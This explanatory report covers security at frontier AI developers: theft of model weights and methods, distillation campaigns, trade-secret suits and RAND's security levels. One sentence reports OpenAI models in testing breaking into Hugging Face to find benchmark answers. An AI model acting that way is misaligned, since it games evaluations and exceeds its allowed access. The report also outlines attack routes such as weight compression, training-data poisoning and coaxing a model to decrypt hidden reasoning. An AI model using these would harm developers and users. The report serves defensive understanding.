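# Security culture and threat management in organisations developing advanced AI

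## What AI developers protect, and from whom

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, owns assets that rivals and foreign governments would like to have, including its code and models. It can't lock them away, because researchers have to read the code to improve it and engineers need access to the model to run it. A person with enough access to do that work generally has enough to steal some of the code or the model. Most disputes about security in these companies eventually involve this problem.

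Threat management means working out which dangers deserve attention and what to do about them. Security culture is the shared beliefs and habits that shape how people treat security when nobody is checking, such as whether a researcher locks her screen before going for coffee or tells a friend at another company what she worked on that week. A company needs both, because security rules protect very little if staff ignore them.

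### Threat, vulnerability and risk

A ten-person start-up might keep its only trained model on a server in a back room, with the password on a note beside the screen. A contractor who works in the office and has a friend at a rival firm is a threat, meaning someone who could do harm and might want to. The note is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that would let him do it. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with the size of the loss. If the founders estimate a 2 per cent chance that he copies the model this year, and a loss of $5 million if he does, the expected loss for the year is $100,000. Throwing away the note is obviously worth it, but searching everybody's bags at the door may well not be.

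A threat model is a statement of what an organisation protects, from whom, and by which routes an attacker could reach it. The founders' version might be "the model file, from a rival, by way of anyone who enters the back room". It deliberately leaves a great deal out, because a firm that tries to guard everything against everybody cannot decide which protections to put in place first. Frontier developers find it harder than the start-up does to estimate their risk, because they have no long record of model thefts from which to calculate a likelihood, and the size of the loss depends on what other people could do with the model, which the developer itself may not fully know.

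### What there is to lose

Most of the public discussion concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which concentrates on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model, namely the computing power, the data and the training techniques developed over time. The study cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who has the weights needs only the computers to run them and the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), and RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting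 models while they serve customers, points out that a competitor could then sell the model's services at negligible extra cost.

The value of a stolen copy is less clear when the thief could download a decent model for free. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, a thief gains a lead of up to about a year, which shrinks as open-weight models improve. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the possible loss higher, at years of technological advantage. Both could be right about different thefts, since a year's lead could matter enormously if the stolen model has a dangerous ability that no open-weight model has yet, but hardly matters if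 it is only slightly better at routine tasks such as writing emails.

Model weights are easier to defend because their files are very large. RAND put the frontier models of 2024 in the terabytes and argued that this makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or block. Most staff don't need to read the whole file, so a company can let them use the model through an interface that doesn't allow copying. Size is a weaker defence than it was, though. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker can shrink the weights before smuggling them out of a data centre. Weights are also easier to keep in one controlled place during training than during daily use. *CloakLM* describes training clusters as fairly uniform and tightly controlled, while a model that serves customers may run on rented chips in shared data centres across several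 regions, with the same weights staying in place through millions of requests.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, can't be locked away in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, finds them scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation, or by leaving a screen where a visitor can see it. The study lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories, many of which don't involve getting through a company's network defences. RAND's earlier study made a similar point about a model's architecture, which is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and which many more people need to know. A company can monitor its network for a terabyte-sized transfer, but it has no equivalent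 way to detect an employee revealing an insight in conversation.

Source code lies somewhere in between, because it consists of files that someone can copy, but a large part of the staff opens those files every day. Training data varies more. Much of it comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, as RAND notes, so the developer never had exclusive control of it and loses little if somebody copies it. The developer loses more if the copied data is private, such as records of how customers used a product or examples that paid experts wrote. Plans are also an asset, including release dates, research priorities and planned spending on chips, and they tend to be kept in email and meeting notes, where nobody thinks of them as secrets.

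The last asset is the model's integrity, meaning that the model is what its developer thinks it is. An attacker who alters the weights, or adds chosen examples to the training data, could make the model behave badly in circumstances the attacker selects. Such an attack doesn't require taking any data out of the company, so a company that monitors only for outgoing data would miss it. RAND calls integrity important but leaves it outside the scope of its 2024 study. That is reasonable for a single study, but a company that bases its security on the study could neglect integrity by accident.

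### Competitors, insiders and states

Competitors want to catch up without paying the full cost of development. Some of their methods are ordinary business, such as hiring people. Others are disputed, above all distillation, in which one developer puts questions to another's model and trains its own on the answers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that many firms distil legitimately, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and lists hostile distillation separately from industrial espionage (CNAS, 2026). The separation makes sense because the copier uses access that the developer provides. Google's threat analysts, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*, describe a rise in attempts to extract its models' abilities through legitimate access rather than by breaking into networks. US security agencies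 have since accused six firms based in China of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In these cases the copier gains some of the model's abilities but does not obtain its weights.

An insider is anyone with authorised access who could use it, knowingly or not, to cause harm. This includes an engineer who copies files the week before she resigns and a colleague who pastes a password into the wrong window.

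States may want the technology for their armies, intelligence services or industries, and they can spend more time and money getting it than a company can. They can also coerce people, which a rival firm mostly can't. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

One person can fill two of these roles. When a foreign service or a rival company pays an engineer for files, the developer faces an insider backed by an outside organisation's resources. Treating this as only one kind of threat leads to the wrong defences. Protections against foreign hackers won't stop an engineer who logs in with his own account, and a manager looking for disgruntled staff may overlook a contented employee who is also being paid by someone else.

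Criminals who steal for money do not quite fit this scheme. In October 2026 intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators traced the first intrusion to a well-known, financially motivated group. Fireworks said it was part of a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack a company's access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen such attacks run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. These criminals want to use models that someone else pays for, and they may have no interest in the weights. But they could presumably sell weights too, if they obtained some and knew a buyer.

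What an attacker does matters as much as who the attacker is. Theft means taking a copy for one's own use. The owner still has the original, and the thief usually wants the theft to go unnoticed. Sabotage means damaging or altering something the owner relies on. Disclosure means passing information to people who aren't supposed to have it, or publishing it, which makes the breach obvious to everyone. The person who discloses it may believe that the public ought to know.

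A data theft that might look minor at first can also lead to sabotage of other people's computers. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to some of its stored data. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker used that key to copy records of coding sessions, found working credentials in some of them, and used these to get into Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October the attacker planted a tampered version of an Anthropic coding extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

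### Security and safety

In the AI industry, security means guarding against people who intend harm, while safety means guarding against accidents and harmful behaviour by the model itself. A lock on the server room is a security measure, and training a model to refuse to help with a weapon is a safety measure. The two can conflict, because safety researchers often want more outsiders to examine a model and more findings published, and security teams tend to see both as extra ways for sensitive information to leak.

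Safety and security also depend on each other. *AI Security Priorities* notes that many safeguards are built into a model's weights, so anyone who steals a copy could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief lacks a legitimate developer's legal, commercial and reputational reasons to be careful. A single theft could therefore undo much of a company's safety work, even if that work was excellent. A safety failure at one company can also cause a security breach at another. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to a benchmark, though OpenAI said there was no malicious intent, according to Fortune (2026).

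### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they knew of other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Leaks are distinct from theft. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

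The press seems to have reported no confirmed theft from a frontier developer since then, up to mid-November 2026. The closest case is the October breach of Fireworks, which hosts models but doesn't train frontier ones. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's confirmation on 9 November that, for a limited set of accounts, the breach had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The company has therefore confirmed that intruders reached weights, though an incomplete set may be of no use to anybody.

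How the news came out is probably more instructive than the loss. *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer David (2026), recounts that Fireworks's first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. About a month later, with outside investigators at work, the company had such evidence. The first statement may have been honest, since "no evidence" a few days into an investigation mostly reflects how far the investigators have got.

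The public might never learn that a model's weights were stolen. A thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. An intruder with valid credentials looks like a member of staff or a supplier. Uber, another Fireworks customer, told the authorities that an attacker had read drivers' licence data with the supplier's own credentials, and David notes that Uber's alerts never fired. A developer that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to say little about it. Governments may know of thefts that they keep classified, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence.

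If thefts of model weights rarely become public, the absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone initially thinks it 30 per cent likely that a thief has taken a frontier model's weights, and that such a theft would have had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate to about 26 per cent. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 90 per cent, their estimate should fall to about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often thefts come to light. The rate is surely high for leaks onto the open internet, which are public by definition, but it could be very low for a state that copies a file and keeps quiet. A record of one or two leaks and no thefts from frontier developers is about what one would expect whether or not a careful thief had taken weights.

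Under the same calculation, whatever figures are used, the absence of reported thefts can lower the estimated probability that a theft has occurred or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Anyone who takes that absence as a sign of how skilled the thieves must be is therefore mistaken, and needs other evidence for the suspicion.

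## Competitors, departing staff and copied models

A theft of model weights may never be discovered, but a company that thinks a rival has taken its secrets through a former employee often sues. Both sides then have to put their claims in writing. Much of what rivals do to catch up is lawful. A company may hire a competitor's engineers, read its papers, and buy its products to study them, but it may not use confidential files that the engineers bring with them.

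### The test for a trade secret

Companies in these disputes mainly use a US law called the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. According to Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple’s lawsuit become OpenAI’s biggest legal threat?*, the owner must identify the information, show that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and prove that the information had economic value because the public didn't know it. The owner must also show that the defendant obtained the secret by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation, or used or disclosed it despite having reason to know that it had no right to. The act allows competitors to work out the same thing independently or by reverse engineering, which means studying a product to find out how it works.

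Suppose a developer discovers that feeding training data to a model in a certain order cuts the cost of training by a tenth. The recipe is valuable while rivals don't know it, and describing it in a conference paper would end the secrecy. If the developer leaves it in a folder that every contractor and visitor can open, a rival who obtains it can argue that the developer never took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The developer may then lose in court even if a contractor clearly copied the recipe on purpose.

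Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep security practices they can show a judge, whether or not those practices prevent much theft. Confidentiality agreements, access records and exit interviews help show that a company took reasonable measures, as would the restrictions OpenAI introduced in its offices in 2025. But the practices that look best in court are not always the most useful. Stamping "confidential" on every document costs almost nothing and won't deter an engineer who has decided to copy one. It may even do harm, because staff can no longer tell from the stamp which documents need care.

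### Changing jobs in California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple all have their headquarters in California, where the law voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which are contract terms that stop an employee from joining a rival. A researcher can therefore leave one developer and start at another within days, taking her skills with her, including those she developed there. She may not take files, which belong to her old employer, and trade-secret law and her confidentiality agreement still bind her. Prosecutors may bring charges in serious cases, as they did against a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI secrets.

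Without non-competes, a Californian employer has few legal ways to slow down a departing engineer other than a trade-secret claim. This makes the motives behind such claims hard to judge. An employer may sue because it has lost files or because it wants to discourage other staff from leaving, and the complaint would look much the same in both cases.

### xAI against its former staff and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li for allegedly stealing trade secrets. A month later it sued OpenAI, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. xAI claimed that eight former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI. OpenAI replied that nothing connected it to anything they might have taken.

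Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. She let xAI revise its complaint, but dismissed the new version for good on 15 June. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, she did so because xAI still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

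In dismissing the case, Lin considered whether the facts in xAI's complaint, if true, would amount to a wrong by OpenAI. She didn't decide whether the eight people took anything, and her ruling doesn't settle xAI's separate suit against Li. Some news reports, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), therefore go a little too far in describing the ruling as xAI failing to prove its case. A developer can lose files to departing staff and still have no claim against their new employer, unless it can point to something the new employer did. That is difficult, because most of the evidence is on the new employer's computers.

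### Apple and OpenAI

Apple made more detailed allegations when it sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026. The dispute concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but it raises the same questions about departing staff. The complaint names two former Apple employees, the engineer Chang Liu and OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan. According to Mint's *What Apple accuses OpenAI of in explosive trade secret lawsuit?*, Apple claims that Liu kept his work laptop when he left, found that a login bug still let him into Apple's systems, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also claims that he coached an Apple engineer who was interviewing at OpenAI on how to copy files without alerting Apple's security team. Tan allegedly asked candidates to bring physical components to interviews for "show and tell".

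Unlike xAI's, these allegations concern OpenAI's own conduct. Apple doesn't claim that hiring its staff is unlawful. By Apple's count, reported by Anadolu Agency, more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple later accused at least 11 more people of keeping or using its information. With Liu and Tan, that makes at least 13, or about 3 per cent of those who moved, so even if every accusation is true, the great majority did nothing that Apple has complained of. The small share doesn't clear OpenAI, though, because one of the accused runs its hardware division.

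OpenAI, Liu and Tan deny the allegations. OpenAI argues that Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft and has listed only generic categories of hardware information instead of specific secrets. According to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI*, OpenAI also says that Apple encouraged staff to work through their personal iCloud accounts, and that the login error makes it impossible to treat Liu's continued access as deliberate theft. If a court accepts the claim about iCloud accounts, it could also weaken Apple's claim to have taken reasonable measures. An employer that mixes work files with private accounts will find it hard to say later which files a leaver took and which were still on their phone.

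At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to order OpenAI to stop using the disputed information. OpenAI then promised not to use it while the case continues. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that the judge can enforce the promise, and that OpenAI must make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Apple later called the arrangement an order, whereas Larson, in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*, calls it a voluntary agreement. It gives Apple most of the protection it wanted for now, but doesn't establish that anyone stole anything.

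Late in October Davila allowed Apple's lawyers to look for evidence on Liu's personal Mac mini and in his activity in ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools since 23 January, as TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l’esame di un Mac mini* reports. Davila refused to fast-track Apple's broadest requests about OpenAI's devices and internal investigations.

OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November. It alleges that a worker who left Apple for OpenAI, then returned to Apple after six months, sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Apple*, OpenAI also claims that he presented its hardware plans to senior Apple executives at Apple's request. Apple says it has found no evidence of this. OpenAI also objects to Apple's employment agreements, which bar former staff from recruiting their old colleagues for a year and, according to OpenAI,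 treat nearly everything an employee learns at Apple as private. In a filing quoted in Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, OpenAI calls these terms "a trap" that Apple can spring on almost anyone who leaves for a competitor. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027. As of late November 2026, no court had decided whether either company stole from the other.

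### Rebuilding a method from memory

Departing engineers can take useful knowledge to a competitor without taking any files. For example, an engineer might spend two years learning how to stop large training runs from failing halfway, then hand in her laptop and move to a rival. Three months later, when the rival's training run begins to fail, she could repair it in an afternoon with settings she remembers from her old job.

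Her old employer has a reasonable case. A trade secret can be information in any form, so it doesn't much matter that she carried the settings in her head. They probably qualify if the employer guarded them and they save millions of dollars. She has probably also signed a promise not to use them. The rival can answer that it hired her to repair training runs, and that California law deliberately leaves her free to do so.

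The answer should depend on how specific her memory is. Six exact numbers that nobody would guess are her old employer's secret. Knowing to check the data before blaming the chips is an ordinary skill that any good engineer would pick up. The cases in between are harder. She may remember 20 approaches that failed, and by steering her new colleagues away from them she could save the rival months of work without any of the old method appearing in its code. A judge could treat those failures as secret too, because they were expensive to discover. But she can't forget them, and asking her to stay silent while her colleagues repeat all 20 would come close to the non-compete that California bans.

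The old employer would also struggle to prove its case, because there is no download to find. If the case reached court, the rival's experiment records would matter a great deal. A long series of failed attempts that gradually approach the right settings suggests independent work, while getting all six numbers right at the first attempt suggests memory. A careful employer therefore asks new staff to say when a task overlaps with their old work, gives that task to somebody else, and keeps the records, though it loses some of the benefit of hiring them. Broad agreements like the ones OpenAI attributes to Apple would be worse for the engineer, because she would risk a lawsuit by using almost anything she had learned, even if it was not secret.

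### Copying a model through its front door

Distillation lets a competitor copy a model's abilities without hiring the developer's staff or accessing its files. The competitor first opens accounts with the developer, under false names if the developer wouldn't knowingly serve it. It then sends many prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as finding bugs in code. It saves the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to give similar answers to the same prompts, which makes that model behave more like the original.

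A copier can also have the original model grade the copy's attempts at tasks, then use the grades as rewards in further training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using Anthropic's model Claude in this way.

None of this requires a break-in, because answering questions is the service the developer sells. A copier's request for help with a piece of code can be identical to an honest customer's. Copiers can be detected, if at all, by the pattern across many accounts.

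On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, according to Just Security, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to disguise it. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It also noticed DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests.

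The campaign that OpenAI described on 30 September targeted the working that its models produce before answering. OpenAI hides most of this working because it is better training material than the answer alone. It does send the working to the customer's software, but as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request so that OpenAI needn't store it. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* explains that the copiers took an encrypted block from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it and write it out. This let them try to get the working without breaking the encryption themselves.

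OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July. On 24 and 25 July the company saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later linked more than 15,000 users to the same pattern. It says it had stopped them all by 28 July. OpenAI doesn't know whether a single actor was responsible for all the activity, but it attributes a core group to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. OpenAI conceded that the attempts were "not necessarily successful", so the number of requests is a poor guide to how much anyone learned.

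The accusation has some support from outside OpenAI. Anthropic reported the same trick in September and also blamed Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Independent researchers had shown by August that the method worked against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their tests make the attack credible but can't show who carried it out, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, competes with Moonshot.

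Moonshot denied in July that it had made its model Kimi K3 by distillation, but this was before OpenAI's post and so doesn't address its details. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to a related accusation from US security agencies. The ministry said that the charges lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet. The ministry is right about distillation, as Anthropic accepts, but that doesn't explain the fraudulent accounts.

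### Theft, breach of contract or imitation

Google calls the copying of its Gemini model intellectual property theft. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* points out the humour in these companies complaining about data theft. The joke has a point, because AI developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. A developer that defends this training as learning needs to explain why it is theft for a rival to learn from its model's answers.

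"Theft" seems the wrong word for copying a model's ordinary answers. The developer gives them to anyone with an account, so they are hardly secret, and trade-secret law generally allows studying a product to imitate it. Breach of contract fits better, because a customer who agrees not to train a competing model on the answers and then does so has broken a promise. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint as a violation of its terms of service. Without such a promise, the copying is close to ordinary imitation.

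A trade-secret claim over the July campaign would be much stronger than one over ordinary answers, because the campaign involved fraudulent accounts and hidden reasoning. Misrepresentation is an improper means under the federal act, and a developer that encrypts its model's reasoning has plainly tried to keep it secret. The claim could still fail if the developer can't prove who ran the accounts, or if a judge decides that sending the reasoning to customers, even encrypted, was not a reasonable way to protect it.

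Even a good legal claim may achieve little against a company in another country whose government rejects the accusation. OpenAI's published response was mostly technical. The company banned or restricted accounts, tightened its sign-up checks, and closed a route that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents.

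## State attackers and the security levels meant to stop them

Lawsuits and account bans do little to stop an intelligence service. It can bribe an engineer or tamper with equipment on its way to a data centre, and a Californian court can't make it hand over its laptops. The usual scale for comparing such attackers and the defences against them comes from RAND's 2024 study of how to secure model weights.

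### Five attackers and five levels

RAND first listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a weights file, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and getting round that system, such as by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The remaining four are unusual routes into data and networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which means bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors somewhere. Some require only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

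Experts then scored how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. The table condenses the class definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. Each class has all the abilities of the classes above it in the table.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
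| OC1 | One person with limited training, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources and much more access | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's help, one year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4 |
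| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The scores largely determine each defence's security level, which is the lowest one whose attackers could realistically use the attack it stops. Eight of the 38 attack vectors look infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals can reasonably ignore them.

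SL1 is roughly what a careful small company already does, with two-step logins, antivirus software and a record of who opened the weights. SL2 extends good practice to the whole company and adds outside testers and fake phishing emails to see which staff fall for them. SL3 is the first level designed for attackers who may be employees. It reduces the number of people who can access the weights and calls for a security team of two dozen people or 5 per cent of the staff, whichever is larger.

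At SL4 the developer enforces the limits at the most important points in hardware instead of software. It also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. SL5 requires protection equal to what the US government gives its most restricted Top Secret material. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed.

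RAND groups disgruntled employees with criminal gangs under SL3 because stopping either costs about the same, but the defences only partly overlap. A company that has spent its whole budget on stopping hackers could still be vulnerable to its own staff.

### One weights file, from SL2 to SL5

Suppose a developer has a weights file of one terabyte, and a researcher there wants to experiment on it.

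At SL2 the file is stored encrypted on company servers, never on a laptop. The whole development team may have access. The researcher logs in with a physical security key, the system records the login, and she can copy the file to another server. An attacker who takes over her session can do the same. Over a one-gigabit connection the copy takes a little more than two hours, so the company may discover the theft only when somebody reads the log. RAND does not include insiders among the threats SL2 is meant to stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

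At security level 3 (SL3), employees can no longer read the file of model weights directly. The developer keeps the file in a few central places, and employees use software that answers questions about the model without revealing the weights. Those who need more freedom can work in an isolated room, where no storage device may be brought in or out, or on a server that runs any code but sends out very little data. No more than 20 people can copy the file, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

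RAND's example of such a server sends out 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years. In its other example, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, with a cap of 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take the file, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief could make do with a tenth of the file or less, because compressed models still work fairly well. The 50 accounts could take that much in two months. In a year they could take out 60 per cent of the file's size, whereas RAND suggests a total limit of 1 per cent. A developer that copied the monthly allowance without checking the total would have much weaker protection than it thought.

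At SL4, the model weights are kept in a protected site, which may be one machine or a whole data centre. The site's cabling limits the total data that can leave in a year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights file. Researchers can't bring phones near the site, and neither one person nor two people together can access the machines without further approval. Changes to the code that handles the weights are delayed by at least 24 hours so that colleagues can object. This delay prevents an attacker who has secretly taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight.

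The limit also restricts legitimate use. Five per cent of a terabyte is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 23 million words of English a day, which gives 100,000 customers 230 words each. At that rate, a service with 100 million customers would need a thousand such sites, each with its own copy of the weights to guard. Larger weights files or compressed text would reduce that number, though probably not by a factor of a thousand. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

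At SL5, the research copy sits on a network with no outside connection. Someone supervises everyone who goes near it, including senior staff. If the developer loses the encryption keys, nobody can recover them. If the system fails, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it, even while customers wait. An attacker would probably need tampered hardware or several recruited employees. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

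### Methods that fit into a conversation

Most of these defences do not stop an algorithmic insight from leaking. A page describing a training method takes up about three kilobytes, so it would pass through the 400-kilobyte limit in under half a minute. Someone could also remember the insight and walk out of the most isolated room with it. RAND's 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the framework to such insights, drawing on 20 specialists who took part in a workshop in May 2025 and in later interviews.

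Six of the study's 44 vectors are new. Five of them are simple: former employees, drawing people out in conversation, watching or listening from outside the building, doing so from inside, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. In the sixth, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model reveals secrets when prompted. The specialists rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1 amateurs, because exploiting exposed passwords and careless staff takes little skill.

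Even the most valuable insights can be small and easy to copy. Workshop participants thought that an insight as simple as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak in a chat at a party. Methods can also be worth more than weights, because a thief can use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. But the thief needs chips and engineers to use a stolen method, and it loses its value once others discover it independently.

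The study sets five insight security levels in addition to its protections for model weights. The main tool is compartmentalisation, which starts at the second level as an informal habit of sharing information only with the teams that need it. Many of the rules added at the top levels apply mainly to researchers' lives outside their computer use. By the fourth level, staff must report certain relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel, and the company may plant false information to trace leaks. At the fifth, the company bans remote work on the protected methods and provides living quarters on site.

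The specialists agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some specialists from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence work thought them essential. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it has seen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow a developer to choose different levels for its weights and its methods, such as the fourth for weights and the second for methods. That could make sense if attackers want the weights more, but a state that finds the weights too hard to steal may go after the methods instead.

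### The draft standard for SL5

RAND's 2024 study left much of the engineering for SL5 unresolved. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to work it out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard, version 0.1. About 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier developers, contribute to the technical work. The draft's acknowledgements list senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a caveat that this doesn't mean they endorse it.

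The design has one closed network inside another. The outer network connects the developer's sites and has no link to the internet. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that run them. A researcher would leave her phone behind and enter through a pair of interlocking doors. She would work in a room that normally has no windows or wireless equipment, with at least two authorised people present. She could try code fairly freely on the outer network, but she couldn't type commands directly into an enclave, because any code that touches the weights would first have to pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature. Results would come back through a link whose hardware limits its speed.

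Each enclave has to fit inside one building, and anything too big for the slow link travels between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may rule out training one model across several data centres. They also don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. The link's speed limit works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out, which the draft states as an assumption.

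The public can't reach any part of the network. The draft is mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, and which therefore earns more from using them internally than from selling access. Such a developer wouldn't need to send answers to millions of customers through a slow cable. But if it also serves the same model to the public from an ordinary data centre, a thief can take that copy instead. The developer would have to keep its best model to itself, or accept that the enclave protects only the models it hasn't released.

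Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and changes to chip designs.

### What developers promise, and what intruders have reached

RAND's benchmarks are guidance, not a certification scheme, so a developer that claims to meet a level is largely relying on its own assessment. Developers' public policies are more useful for finding out which attackers they don't claim to stop. Anthropic's May 2025 policy excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, which it applied that month to its strongest model. The standard therefore falls short of RAND's SL3, which requires protection against insiders too.

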